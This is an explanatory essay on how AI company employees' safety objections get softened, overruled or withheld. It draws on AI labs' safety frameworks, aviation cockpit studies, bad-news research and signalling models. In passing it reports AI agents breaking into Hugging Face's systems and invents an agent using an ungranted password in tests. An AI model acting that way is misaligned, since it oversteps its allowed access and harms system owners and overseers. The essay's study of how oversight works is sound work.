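# Internal dissent at AI companies: how employees' safety objections are softened, heard and overruled

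## How does a safety warning reach the people who decide at an AI company?

Companies that build advanced AI models employ people to look for dangers in those models before customers use them. Sometimes one of these employees, or a colleague in another job, concludes that a planned launch, test or contract is unsafe or wrong, and tells someone with the authority to change it. Researchers who study organisations treat such an objection as a form of voice, their term for employees raising problems or suggestions with people above them. Leaders may hear an objection and go ahead anyway. The objection may also be softened before it reaches them, so that they never learn how serious the person who raised it thought the problem was. People outside the company can't always tell which of these happened.

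In a hypothetical case, an engineer testing an agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, privately thinks that next week's launch should be stopped. In the launch meeting, the engineer mentions only "some open questions" about the tests. The product lead then writes "safety reviewed, minor concerns" in a summary for the executives. Nobody has lied, but an executive reads the summary and approves the launch without knowing that anyone wanted to stop it.

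### From the test to the record

A warning begins as an observation, and many of these come from evaluators, the staff or outside specialists who test models for dangerous abilities. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), every model the rules cover goes through automated tests, and experts may follow with slower work, such as deliberately trying to misuse the model. Other people notice problems too. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists employee escalation among the ways the company detects incidents, along with automated monitoring, user feedback and notices from regulators or the press.

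The engineer then decided, alone, that "this should stop", but chose to say there were "some open questions". Linguists call this mitigated speech, which makes a warning less direct by phrasing it as a hint or a question. Unless the engineer confided in a friend or kept a note, nobody can later know that the words differed from the judgement.

Other people controlled the meeting and the written summary. The safety staff and the product lead, who is responsible for shipping on time, heard the same mild phrase, and the product lead chose how much of it the executives would read. OpenAI has two formal documents for this stage. A Capabilities Report gives the test results, and a Safeguards Report covers how harm could still happen, how well the protections work, how much risk remains and "any notable limitations" of the information. An engineer's doubt could appear among those limitations if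 whoever compiles the report includes it.

Then an executive or a committee decides, and someone records the decision. Outsiders usually see the record in the form of a system card, the safety report that a company publishes with a model. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results and its reasoning for the decision, but it does not promise to publish objections from staff. A system card can therefore be entirely accurate without mentioning that an employee wanted to stop the release.

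### Who can stop a launch

An engineer cannot decide alone whether a model is developed further or released. Each company sets out who can in its safety framework, its published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before either step. The first frameworks were voluntary promises. They have since become a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance.

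At OpenAI, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the final decision. A committee of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the reports first. It can recommend the launch, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. But OpenAI states that leadership can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's members and its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them. This lets the board stop a launch after leadership has approved it, but whether it uses that power depends on what the directors hear.

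Those rules date from April 2025, and much has changed since. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported. The same month it dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to an incident summary on the OECD's website, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). By November a model needed one safety review before moving from research to use by employees and another before release to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which describes these stages, is vague about the committee's role, saying only that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group.

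A warning can also concern a decision made before launch, such as whether to continue training a model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. That would give staff something to object to months before a launch.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The report and the feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, and the two decide whether to approve the report. Once they approve it, they must send the report, their decision and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees charged with protecting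 the company's public mission. Under these rules, an objection can reach the top of the company in its author's own words, but the policy doesn't forbid condensing the feedback first.

The report needs approval from the board and the trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a company's own models add little to the danger other developers' models already pose. Risk Reports come out every three to six months, not with every model. A model launched between reports needs the officer's approval, and Anthropic publishes a separate risk analysis if the model is significantly more capable.

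Google's framework is the vaguest of the three about who decides. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) commits the company to releasing a model that has reached certain dangerous capability levels only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk. The section on governance names no person or committee, so an employee who had read only the framework would not know whom to persuade. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section "thin". Google (2026) fills part of the gap in an update on its AI responsibility work, which reports that the Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, approves model releases. A separate council brings together senior managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

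All three frameworks deal with the gravest dangers. OpenAI's threshold for "severe harm" is the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. An engineer who fears that a chatbot will feed a lonely user's delusions may be right, but the Preparedness Framework does not cover that objection. It must go through ordinary product review, and the framework does not specify who decides there.

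### What a full warning contains

Suppose the engineer had written this to the executive instead:

> In 4 of 60 test runs, the agent used a password nobody had given it. I think there is about a one-in-five chance that it will do this in a customer's system within a month of launch. It could delete records the customer cannot restore. We should hold the launch until we have locked the password store and repeated the tests. If it doesn't happen again in 300 new runs, I will withdraw this warning.

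The five sentences cover what the engineer saw, how likely harm is, how bad it would be, what the company should do, and what would change the engineer's mind. Likelihood and severity need separate sentences because a leader who hears only "serious" cannot tell a one-in-five chance of lost records from a one-in-a-thousand chance of something far worse. If the engineer doesn't request a specific action, a leader can agree with every word and still launch on schedule. People most easily forget the last sentence, which gives the leader the option of running the 300 tests instead of giving in to the engineer or ignoring them.

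OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to weighing the scale and probability of harm and writing down why it finds the remaining risk acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. So the people who want to launch also have to state what would change their minds.

Many honest objections lack one or more of the five parts. For example, the engineer may not know how likely the harm is. An incomplete warning counts as softened only if its author privately held a stronger view and left it out.

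### Softened, overruled or withheld

Employees soften an objection when they describe a problem to the people in charge as less serious than they privately believe, express less confidence than they have, or ask for less than they want. Showing that this happened requires evidence from the same period of both what an employee believed and what they told the people in charge. For example, it would be enough to have a message in which the employee told a friend "this should not ship" and notes from the meeting where they raised only "some open questions". Recollections from years later are weaker evidence because people who have watched a launch go wrong tend to remember having been more certain than they were.

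An objection is overruled when it reaches the decision-maker, meaning the person or committee who can stop, delay or change the action, but does not change the decision. Showing this requires evidence that the objection arrived, such as an email addressed to the executive, minutes or a reply. Dated messages, like the emails sent before OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, are the right kind of evidence. They often won't show whether the author softened the warning, because a decision-maker can reject a blunt warning as well as a mild one.

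An objection was withheld if the employee never raised it with anyone who could act on it. This is the hardest of the three to prove, because a lack of messages could also mean that nobody was worried. Proof requires the employee to admit it later or an investigator to draw it out in interviews.

In the invented case, the engineer may well feel overruled, but the executive never rejected a request to stop, because none arrived. The engineer softened the objection, the product lead weakened it further when passing it on, and the executive approved a launch with "minor concerns". If the executive had read the five-sentence version and launched anyway, the objection would have been overruled without being softened.

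### Where the evidence comes from

Leaked messages are the record closest to the event, usually written before anyone knew the outcome. But the leaker chooses which messages to release, and an email thread can leave out the phone call in which the decision was made.

Resignation essays give more context but are less precise. In October 2026 David Robinson, who had helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, explained in *The Atlantic* why the company's culture had driven him out. The Indian Express quoted his charge that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" with less care than he thinks necessary. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Both statements could be true, but neither shows what anyone said to an executive before any of those 12 launches. Resignation essays also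 give only the writer's side, and employees who stayed because somebody listened to them have much less reason to write an essay.

Legal agreements can further limit the evidence. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the letter came with few specifics. One of the organisers, Daniel Kokotajlo, made a single concrete complaint in the accompanying *New York Times* article, saying that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a new version of the GPT-4 model in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. The agreements may explain the lack of detail, or the signatories may have had little more to tell. Employees can get around such agreements by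 speaking to the press anonymously, but readers then cannot judge their motives or how close they were to the decision.

A company's post-mortem, its account of what went wrong in an incident, draws on records that nobody else has. But the people who write it work for those whose decisions they describe, and they may be writing with a lawsuit in mind. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general as alleging a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". Such a complaint presents one party's case, though a court may later force the release of internal messages.

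These sources all over-represent failures. When an objection delays a launch by two weeks and the engineers fix the fault, there is no accident to investigate and not much for a reporter to write about. A count of public cases will therefore overstate how often leaders ignore warnings, and nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

Outsiders working inside the companies might eventually correct some of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups. Their assessors will see OpenAI's models, training data and monitoring systems, but much less of what employees tell one another. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers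 worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors has access to Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging tool. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts assessors from Apollo Research, one of the four groups, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

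Apollo's terms, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also bar it from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report this and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

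## Why do employees soften their objections?

An employee who objects to a launch tells someone more senior that their plan is unsafe and asks them to give it up. The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, whose *Politeness* (1987) set out the standard theory of tact, use the word "face" for people's wish to be approved of and their wish to act without interference. In their theory, criticism threatens the first wish and a request threatens the second.

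They proposed that speakers judge how serious the threat is by adding up three things:

W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between speaker and listener, P is the listener's power over the speaker, and R is the size of the imposition, as people in their culture would rank it. The larger the total, W, the more the speaker softens the remark. From least to most softened, the options are plain speech, friendly phrasing, deferential phrasing, a hint that the speaker can later disown, and silence. Withholding an objection is therefore the most extreme way of softening it.

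D, P and R have no units, but the equation still helps rank cases. All three are low when an engineer asks a teammate for one more chart, and high when the same engineer asks an executive they have met twice to miss an announced launch date. R also grows with the size of the request, and serious dangers tend to need expensive remedies. If nothing counteracted this, employees would word their most important warnings most gently.

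*Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication* (Fischer and Orasanu, 1999) sorts pilots' requests to each other into six classes, which show how gently a warning can be worded. The paper's examples concern a storm on the weather radar. The right-hand column gives invented equivalents for the engineer whose agent used a password nobody had given it.

| Class | In the cockpit | In the launch meeting |
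|---|---|---|
| Command | "Turn 30° right." | "Stop the launch." |
| Statement of shared obligation | "I think we need to deviate right about now." | "We need to hold the launch until we've locked the password store." |
| Suggestion | "Let's go around the weather." | "Let's launch two weeks later." |
| Query | "Which direction would you like to deviate?" | "How long would you want to hold the launch?" |
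| Preference | "I think it would be wise to turn left or right." | "I think it would be wise to wait." |
| Hint | "That return at 25 miles looks mean." | "Those password results look odd." |

A listener who gets only a hint has to work out both that there is a problem and what to do about it. Hinting suits a nervous speaker, who can later claim to have been commenting on the data.

### Captains and first officers

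People drop some of their politeness when a danger is urgent. Much of the evidence on how far they drop it comes from airliner cockpits, where voice recorders capture conversations between people of unequal rank.

In *Crew Communication as a Factor in Aviation Accidents* (1986), Goguen, Linde and Murphy split the cockpit transcripts of eight accidents into 1,725 utterances and scored each for directness. Their scale runs from aggravated ("Listen, close that damn window right now") through direct ("Close the window") and mitigated ("Would you close the window?") to highly mitigated ("Please, would you mind closing the window?"). Six airline professionals scored a sample of 31 utterances and agreed with the researchers 80% of the time, which only just met the usual standard for such scales.

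Crew members softened their requests to superiors more than their requests to subordinates. The difference appeared in the six transcripts that the researchers had set aside for testing (p = 0.009), but not clearly in the two they had used to form their hypotheses (p = 0.32). Everyone spoke more directly in an emergency, which the researchers counted as starting only when the whole crew, including the captain, was attending to it. By that definition, a first officer who has spotted a danger that the captain hasn't seen is still in the period when crew members speak less directly, even though a blunt warning would be most useful then.

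The team also examined 62 proposals that needed the captain's approval. Those the captain didn't take up were on average more softly worded (p = 0.008). The soft wording may have made captains less likely to accept them, but a first officer who only half believes in an idea will also phrase it tentatively, and the captain may turn it down because the idea is weak. Every transcript also came from a flight that ended in an accident, so the sample included no crews who spoke just as softly and landed safely.

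One of the eight recordings comes from an Air Florida Boeing 737 that took off with snow and ice on it in January 1982 and crashed into the Potomac River in Washington. Fischer's *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse* includes a paper with Orasanu that reprints the dialogue. While the crew waited for clearance, the first officer pointed out icicles and called de-icing "a losing battle". The captain answered a later proposal to check the aircraft again by saying they would get to go in a minute. During the take-off roll, a frozen indicator gave the crew a false engine reading, and the first officer said, "that's not right". The captain disagreed. The first officer objected once more, then seven seconds later added, "maybe it is".

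Fischer and Orasanu suggest that the warnings may have failed because the first officer only hinted at the problem. That fits most of the dialogue, but with "let's check" the first officer suggested a definite action, and the captain passed over it. "Maybe it is" could have been deference or a real loss of confidence, and the recording doesn't show which.

Fischer and Orasanu gave 157 male pilots from three US airlines eight written incidents in which the other pilot was making a mistake, and asked them to write down exactly what they would say. Captains read about errors by a first officer, and first officers read about the same errors by a captain. Fischer reports that first officers hinted three times as often as captains, while captains gave commands three times as often as first officers. As the danger increased, the share of first officers' replies that were commands, statements of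 obligation or suggestions rose from 24% to 47%, but hints were still their most common type of reply.

The researchers repeated the study with 376 pilots from three European countries and found the same pattern, with a narrower gap between the ranks. In one group, first officers switched mainly to commands when the risk was high, so the habit isn't fixed. About thirty women who flew for US airlines answered the same questions, and rank again predicted directness but gender did not. Outside aviation, James Detert, Ethan Burris and David Harrison found in *Debunking Four Myths about Employee Silence* (2010) that withholding information did not vary with gender, education or income among 439 full-time employees. That counts against the idea that softening is mainly a habit of timid people.

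Politeness theory was less accurate about embarrassment. It predicts that people hint more when a mistake is more humiliating for whoever made it, but pilots in general did not behave that way. Captains facing a serious error used more hints but also more commands. The exception was US first officers in dangerous situations, who became more indirect when the captain's mistake was embarrassing. An engineer who thinks a chief executive has made a bad call about a risky model is in a similar position. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers had to exclude 50 of the 157 pilots, who had not rated the incidents as differing in the intended way.

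These were all first attempts, made on paper. A first officer whose hint had failed might well have spoken more plainly the second time.

Hinting may also be more sensible than it seems. When Fischer and Orasanu asked 63 pilots how effective each wording would be on them, captains rated hints from a first officer above commands. Both ranks rated statements of shared obligation highly, and rated any wording higher when it came with a reason. But Fischer and Orasanu had defined "effective" as fitting the problem while keeping a good atmosphere in the crew, so the ratings partly measure tact and don't show which wording would have led a pilot to turn the aircraft.

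Before airline accidents, crew members often said nothing about a colleague's mistake. In *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), the US National Transportation Safety Board examined 37 major accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which it had faulted the crew. It counted 302 errors, of which 70 were failures to catch a colleague's mistake. These failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents, and first officers made 54 of them. Bad tactical decisions made up 22% of the other errors but 40% of those that went unchallenged. In a typical case, the captain continued an approach to the runway that should have been abandoned.

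The NTSB offered two reasons why first officers find it hard to challenge a captain's mistaken decision. First, they may worry that questioning the decision will look like questioning the captain's authority, which is less of a problem when pointing out a plain slip such as a switch in the wrong position. Second, when the mistake is to continue with a course of action, no particular moment calls for an objection, so the first officer waits, hoping the captain will correct it. An engineer worried about a launch that is going ahead on schedule can likewise keep putting off an objection until the day of the launch.

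The investigators could not tell how many of the 70 errors a colleague had noticed but let pass, rather than missed. At most 70 objections were therefore withheld in those accidents, and possibly far fewer. But the cockpit studies do show that people soften warnings to superiors even when their own lives are at risk, which indifference can't explain.

### Reluctance to pass on bad news

Rank doesn't explain all of the softening either, because people also hesitate to give bad news to equals. In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser had volunteers work on a dummy task. An experimenter announced that an absent participant should phone home, for good news in some sessions and bad news in others. Then an actor playing that participant arrived. Of the 36 volunteers, 35 mentioned the message, but while 82% also said the news was good when it was, only 26% said it was bad when it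 was.

In one experiment, almost all the volunteers delivered a message, but most of those with bad news left out the part that made it urgent. They did this even though they had not caused the bad news and the recipient had no power over them. Psychologists call this reluctance to pass on bad news the MUM effect, from "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages".

People may hold back bad news to protect themselves or to spare the recipient. *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News* (Dibble, 2008) reviewed earlier experiments, most of which suggested that messengers fear the recipient will think less of them. *It's More Than Self-Presentation* (Dibble, 2017) found more evidence of concern for the recipient. It asked students to imagine that they had accidentally seen a close friend's exam result and that the friend wanted to know it. Among the 309 students in the main analysis, reluctance to tell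 the friend averaged 5.44 on a seven-point scale when the friend had failed and 2.27 when the friend had passed. Fear of distressing the friend predicted reluctance strongly, fear of blame predicted it weakly, and fear of making a bad impression did not predict it.

The two findings may reflect different relationships, since most of the earlier studies used strangers. Colleagues fall somewhere between. An engineer who likes the product lead and knows the launch took a year of work may say "some open questions" out of kindness, and protection against retaliation would not change that.

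People can be reluctant to pass on bad news even when they don't face the embarrassment of delivering it in person. In *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, experimenters "lost" postcards on public transport in five European cities. The finders, who had never met the recipients, sent on fewer cards with bad news than with good, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid.

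Dibble also recorded what people said when they had to report a test score to a friend or a stranger. Only those with a low score to report questioned whether the test was valid. An engineer who begins "it could be a problem with the test set-up" may also be softening bad news, or may have found a real problem with the test, and executives would have to ask which.

Employees can also soften an objection by first praising the team's progress, an order that speakers tend to prefer more than listeners do. The Association for Psychological Science's *GM and the Science of Burying Bad News* describes experiments in which a slight majority of people delivering mixed results chose to start with the good news, but more than three-quarters of those receiving them wanted the bad news first.

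### What employees expect to happen

Employees also have beliefs about how speaking up will hurt them. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) draws on interviews with 40 full-time employees in fields such as consulting, finance and advertising, recruited from part-time business courses. According to Psych Safety's summary of the study, 34 of the 40 had at some point felt unable to raise an issue they thought important, and only about half generally felt comfortable speaking up. They most often kept quiet about the competence or performance of a colleague or boss.

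Among forty business students with jobs, the most common reason given for staying silent at work was fear that others would label them, as a troublemaker for instance, and that this would damage relationships they valued. The belief that speaking up would make no difference came third. The group is not a representative sample, and the silence they described could have happened at any point in their careers. Still, few of them needed a threat to keep them quiet. An *Industry Week* survey of 845 line managers, cited in NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, found that only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly.

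Where do such beliefs come from, if not from a boss who punishes people? Detert and Amy Edmondson argued in 2011 that employees carry unspoken rules from job to job, whatever their present manager is like. They identified five:

- The boss will take criticism of a process or product personally if they helped to create it.
- Don't speak up without solid data or a solution.
- Don't go over the boss's head.
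- Don't embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up harms careers.

The rule that objections need solid data is especially harmful in AI safety. Evidence about a new model is usually incomplete before launch because users have not yet tried it. An engineer who has seen a fault in 4 of 60 test runs could spend the remaining week gathering stronger evidence, or mention the fault with so many qualifications that nobody acts on it. The rule against embarrassment leads employees to raise objections in private conversations, which leave no record, instead of in the launch meeting, where several people would remember them.

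Some of these fears are accurate. In a field study and two experiments published in 2012, Burris found that managers rated employees who challenged existing practice as worse performers than those who spoke up in support of it, and were less willing to back their ideas. Managers also saw the challengers as less loyal and more threatening. An employee who rewrites "we should stop" as "here is how we could make this launch even stronger" may therefore be responding sensibly to how managers behave, but the manager no longer hears a request to stop.

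### Shares, contracts and access

The most obvious pressure that AI companies add is money. They pay employees partly in shares that vest, meaning that the employee owns them only after working there for a set time. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the danger of the technology, told Axios in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that he left after four months, before the six required for his shares to vest. He said he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, though he still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

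Employees with unvested shares have a reason to stay at the company, and therefore to stay on good terms with the people who decide whether they keep their jobs. Once the shares vest, employees have a reason to avoid anything that would lower the price. Either motive could lead them to soften a warning. No public evidence shows an employee rewording an objection because of their shares, though anyone who had done so would be unlikely to admit it.

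Contracts limited what employees could say more after they left than while they worked there. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and the company then released former employees from the promise. These terms didn't forbid anyone from telling an executive to stop a launch, so they do little to explain why employees softened their objections in meetings. A vague resignation letter also doesn't prove that its writer signed such a contract. When Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, he wrote of "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers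 Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that his letter did not specify why he was leaving.

Dismissal is a more direct threat, though what employees should learn from one recent case is open to argument. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, at the end of September or the start of October 2026. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports that the company confirmed the dismissals on 1 October and said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October its research leaders added that an investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described in an open letter. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* carries the full statement, in which OpenAI denies ever dismissing anyone for raising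 concerns.

The researchers give a different account. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to Korbak, the company told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR, a nonprofit AI evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models open to monitoring, and the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

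OpenAI has not said what the further breach was, so outsiders can't settle the dispute, but colleagues still have to draw a conclusion. The three wrote that they feared the dismissals and OpenAI's statements about them had chilled a culture of open disagreement. OpenAI replied that its staff debate safety every day, often in highly critical terms. Both could be true for a while if people keep arguing about research but become careful about whom they send it to. An employee who already knew that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had opposed one of its product plans, might assume, without knowing what the breach was, that objecting is risky.

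Employees who object can lose access long before anyone fires them. Someone who has annoyed the product team may stop getting invitations to launch reviews and hear about the next model only when customers do. Milliken and colleagues saw this in more ordinary workplaces, where the social consequences of speaking up could leave an employee unable to influence anything. So employees ration their objections. The engineer makes only a mild remark about the password problem, to keep some influence for when a more dangerous model arrives. That can be a good decision once, but the engineer could use the same reasoning to wait again when that model arrives, since it will have a successor too.

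### Who joins and who leaves

The mood of a launch meeting also depends on who attends. An OpenAI employee said on a public forum that the company's staff are strongly self-selected, because many people who fear that AI could cause human extinction refuse to work there. Among those who do join, the employee said, it is common for the people who care most to find the work very stressful and leave. The employee said that most people with these fears had left because they felt sidelined or unhappy, and could think of only one whom OpenAI had arguably fired for acting on them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in circumstances the employee called complicated. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* gives leaks as the reported reason for his dismissal. The employee's count does not include the three researchers of 2026.

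This is one insider's impression, but the employee had little reason to invent it, and it is more believable than the idea that executives deliberately target people who worry. The employee thought the explanation was mostly mundane. OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year, which makes a shared culture hard to maintain, and most people at most companies don't hold strong views about where their work is leading. Another participant objected that OpenAI was once full of people who did hold such views. The participant argued that if worried applicants stay away and worried staff feel sidelined, the company has filtered them out, whatever anyone intended.

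The discussion had begun with an essay arguing that a company can act against the wishes of all its employees without anyone plotting it. The company can hire people who are reluctant to speak up, keep awareness of a risk within a small team, or underfund that team until its members leave. Each employee expects to be replaced if they refuse alone, even though a joint refusal would seriously harm the company. The author had no inside knowledge and offered these as possibilities.

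Selection works differently from fear. Employees who aren't worried have no objection to soften, so their mild comments in meetings are honest. But when fewer people share a concern, a blunt warning from someone who is still worried sounds more eccentric. In his resignation essay, which Mint quotes, David Robinson wrote that OpenAI's approach to safety "starts with unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". When most people assume that the next fix will work, asking for a halt can look like doubting the team.

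### Rivals and resignation

Some employees hold back because they think slowing their own company would let a more careless competitor take the lead and make the world less safe. Someone who believes this may ask for two more days of tests when they would like two more months. The argument has some merit, because a leading company can publish its safety methods, press for better laws and set an example, which it couldn't do if it went bankrupt.

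Employees of competing companies all find the same argument convincing. Yoshua Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, writes that each American company claims to be the only one that will use the technology morally. At most one of them can be right. Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's models, now runs a nonprofit that is recruiting the people he is urging to leave, but that doesn't affect the logic of his point. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pushing ahead.

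Other employees no longer think their choice matters. In a *Time* interview that Bengio quotes, Coxon described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among colleagues. He said they had accepted that the race was happening and believed the best they could do was "put their head down" and make their own work as safe as possible, even if they saw a decent chance of everything spiralling out of control. Coxon was at Anthropic for only four months and was describing a mood, so we can't infer from his remark how many people felt this way or what they said in meetings.

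Fatalism would probably weaken an employee's request for a halt more than their description of the danger. A fatalist has no particular reason to understate the test results or the likelihood of harm, but sees no point in asking for a halt they believe will never come. The executive therefore gets an accurate description of the danger but no request to stop.

Over time an employee may also come to believe the milder version of their objection. Bengio says he spent years playing down his colleagues' warnings, "believing what I needed to believe" to continue the work he loved. This is motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. By then the employee's private opinion matches what they say in the meeting, so even their messages to friends would contain no stronger objection.

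## What information is lost when an objection is softened?

An executive who hears that the safety staff have "some concerns" can't tell whether the engineer who raised them wants to stop the launch or tidy up the documentation, because staff use the same phrase for both. How much this matters depends on how often staff use the phrase about launches that turn out to be fine.

Suppose that 5% of planned launches have a serious problem. When the problem is real, staff say "do not launch" 30% of the time, "some concerns" 60% of the time and nothing 10% of the time. When there is no serious problem, the figures are 1%, 40% and 59%. Over 2,000 launches, that gives:

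| What staff say | Launches with a serious problem | Launches without one | Chance of a serious problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do not launch" | 30 | 19 | 61% |
| "Some concerns" | 60 | 760 | 7% |
| Nothing | 10 | 1,121 | 0.9% |
| All launches | 100 | 1,900 | 5% |

An executive who hears "do not launch" should estimate a 61% chance of a serious problem, because 30 of the 49 launches that receive that objection have one. The executive's initial estimate of 5% should rise only to 7% after hearing "some concerns", and should fall below 1% if no one objects.

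"Some concerns" is nearly useless here because staff use it for 40% of sound launches. If they used it for only 5% of them, 60 of the 155 launches described that way would have a serious problem, and the executive's estimate of the risk would rise to 39%. A mild warning about a real danger is therefore less informative partly because colleagues give the same warning about so many sound launches.

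Whether the executive should delay depends on how much more harmful a serious problem is than an unnecessary delay. If it is ten times as harmful, the executive should delay whenever the chance of a problem is above 10%. That means delaying after "do not launch" and going ahead after "some concerns", which lets 70 of the 100 serious problems through. If a problem is twenty times as harmful, the threshold falls to 5% and the executive should delay in both cases. That catches 90 of the serious problems but also holds up 779 sound launches, which no company would accept for long.

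Suppose the staff who gave the 60 mild warnings about real problems had said "do not launch" instead. The executive would catch the same 90 problems while delaying only 19 sound launches. This comparison assumes that all of those staff privately thought the launch should stop, but in practice some would have been unsure.

### Three layers of management

Suppose next that a warning passes through three managers before it reaches the executive. Each passes on "do not launch" 70% of the time and otherwise changes it to "some concerns". The chance that all three keep the strong wording is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. Staff used that wording for 30% of real problems, so the executive now hears "do not launch" for about 10% of them, even though each manager passes on most of the strong warnings they receive.

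The strong warnings that do arrive are as credible as before, because managers weaken true and false alarms at the same rate, but the executive hears them a third as often. About 80 of the 100 real problems now arrive as "some concerns", still mixed in with more than 770 sound launches. Even an executive who knew exactly how often managers weaken warnings should infer only a 9% chance of a serious problem from "some concerns".

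Real managers have reasons for weakening warnings. One who knows that the engineer's test equipment was faulty gives the executive better information by toning the warning down. But managers also have aims of their own. In *Hierarchical cheap talk*, Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada (2013) analysed chains in which everyone who handles a message may want to influence the final decision. They looked for equilibria, patterns of behaviour that nobody gains by changing alone. They found that if nobody chooses messages at random, intermediaries cannot improve the information that gets through, and their order makes no difference. An executive in such a chain gains nothing by moving a manager who shades the truth to a different position in it. These results no longer hold if people do randomise.

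### When the employee wants more caution than the leader

Information can also disappear when nobody is being polite. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a well-informed sender who advises a receiver with somewhat different aims. In a simple version, an employee knows how severe a problem is, on a scale from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely. The leader doesn't know, and has to choose a level of caution, y. The leader would like y to match the severity, s, while the employee would like a little more caution than that, by an amount b:

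Leader's loss = (y − s)²

Employee's loss = (y − s − b)²

The employee faces no direct penalty for exaggerating, and the leader can't check what they say. Suppose b is 0.1 and the leader believes any number the employee gives. An employee who sees a severity of 0.5 will then report 0.6 to get the caution they want. The leader works this out and starts subtracting 0.1, so the employee adds more, and soon the leader can't infer the exact severity from the report. Crawford and Sobel showed that the employee can credibly report only which of several ranges the severity falls in.

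With two ranges, "minor" and "serious", the border between them can't be just anywhere. Call it a. On hearing "minor", the leader chooses the middle of the lower range, a/2, and on hearing "serious", the middle of the upper range, (1 + a)/2. An employee who sees a severity exactly at the border must like both outcomes equally, or people near the border would switch words. The caution that this employee wants, a + b, must therefore lie halfway between the leader's two choices:

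a + b = ½ × [a/2 + (1 + a)/2], which gives a = ½ − 2b

When b is 0.1, the border between "minor" and "serious" is at a severity of 0.3. The leader sets caution at 0.15 for a "minor" objection and at 0.65 for a "serious" one, even if the serious objection's true severity is 0.95.

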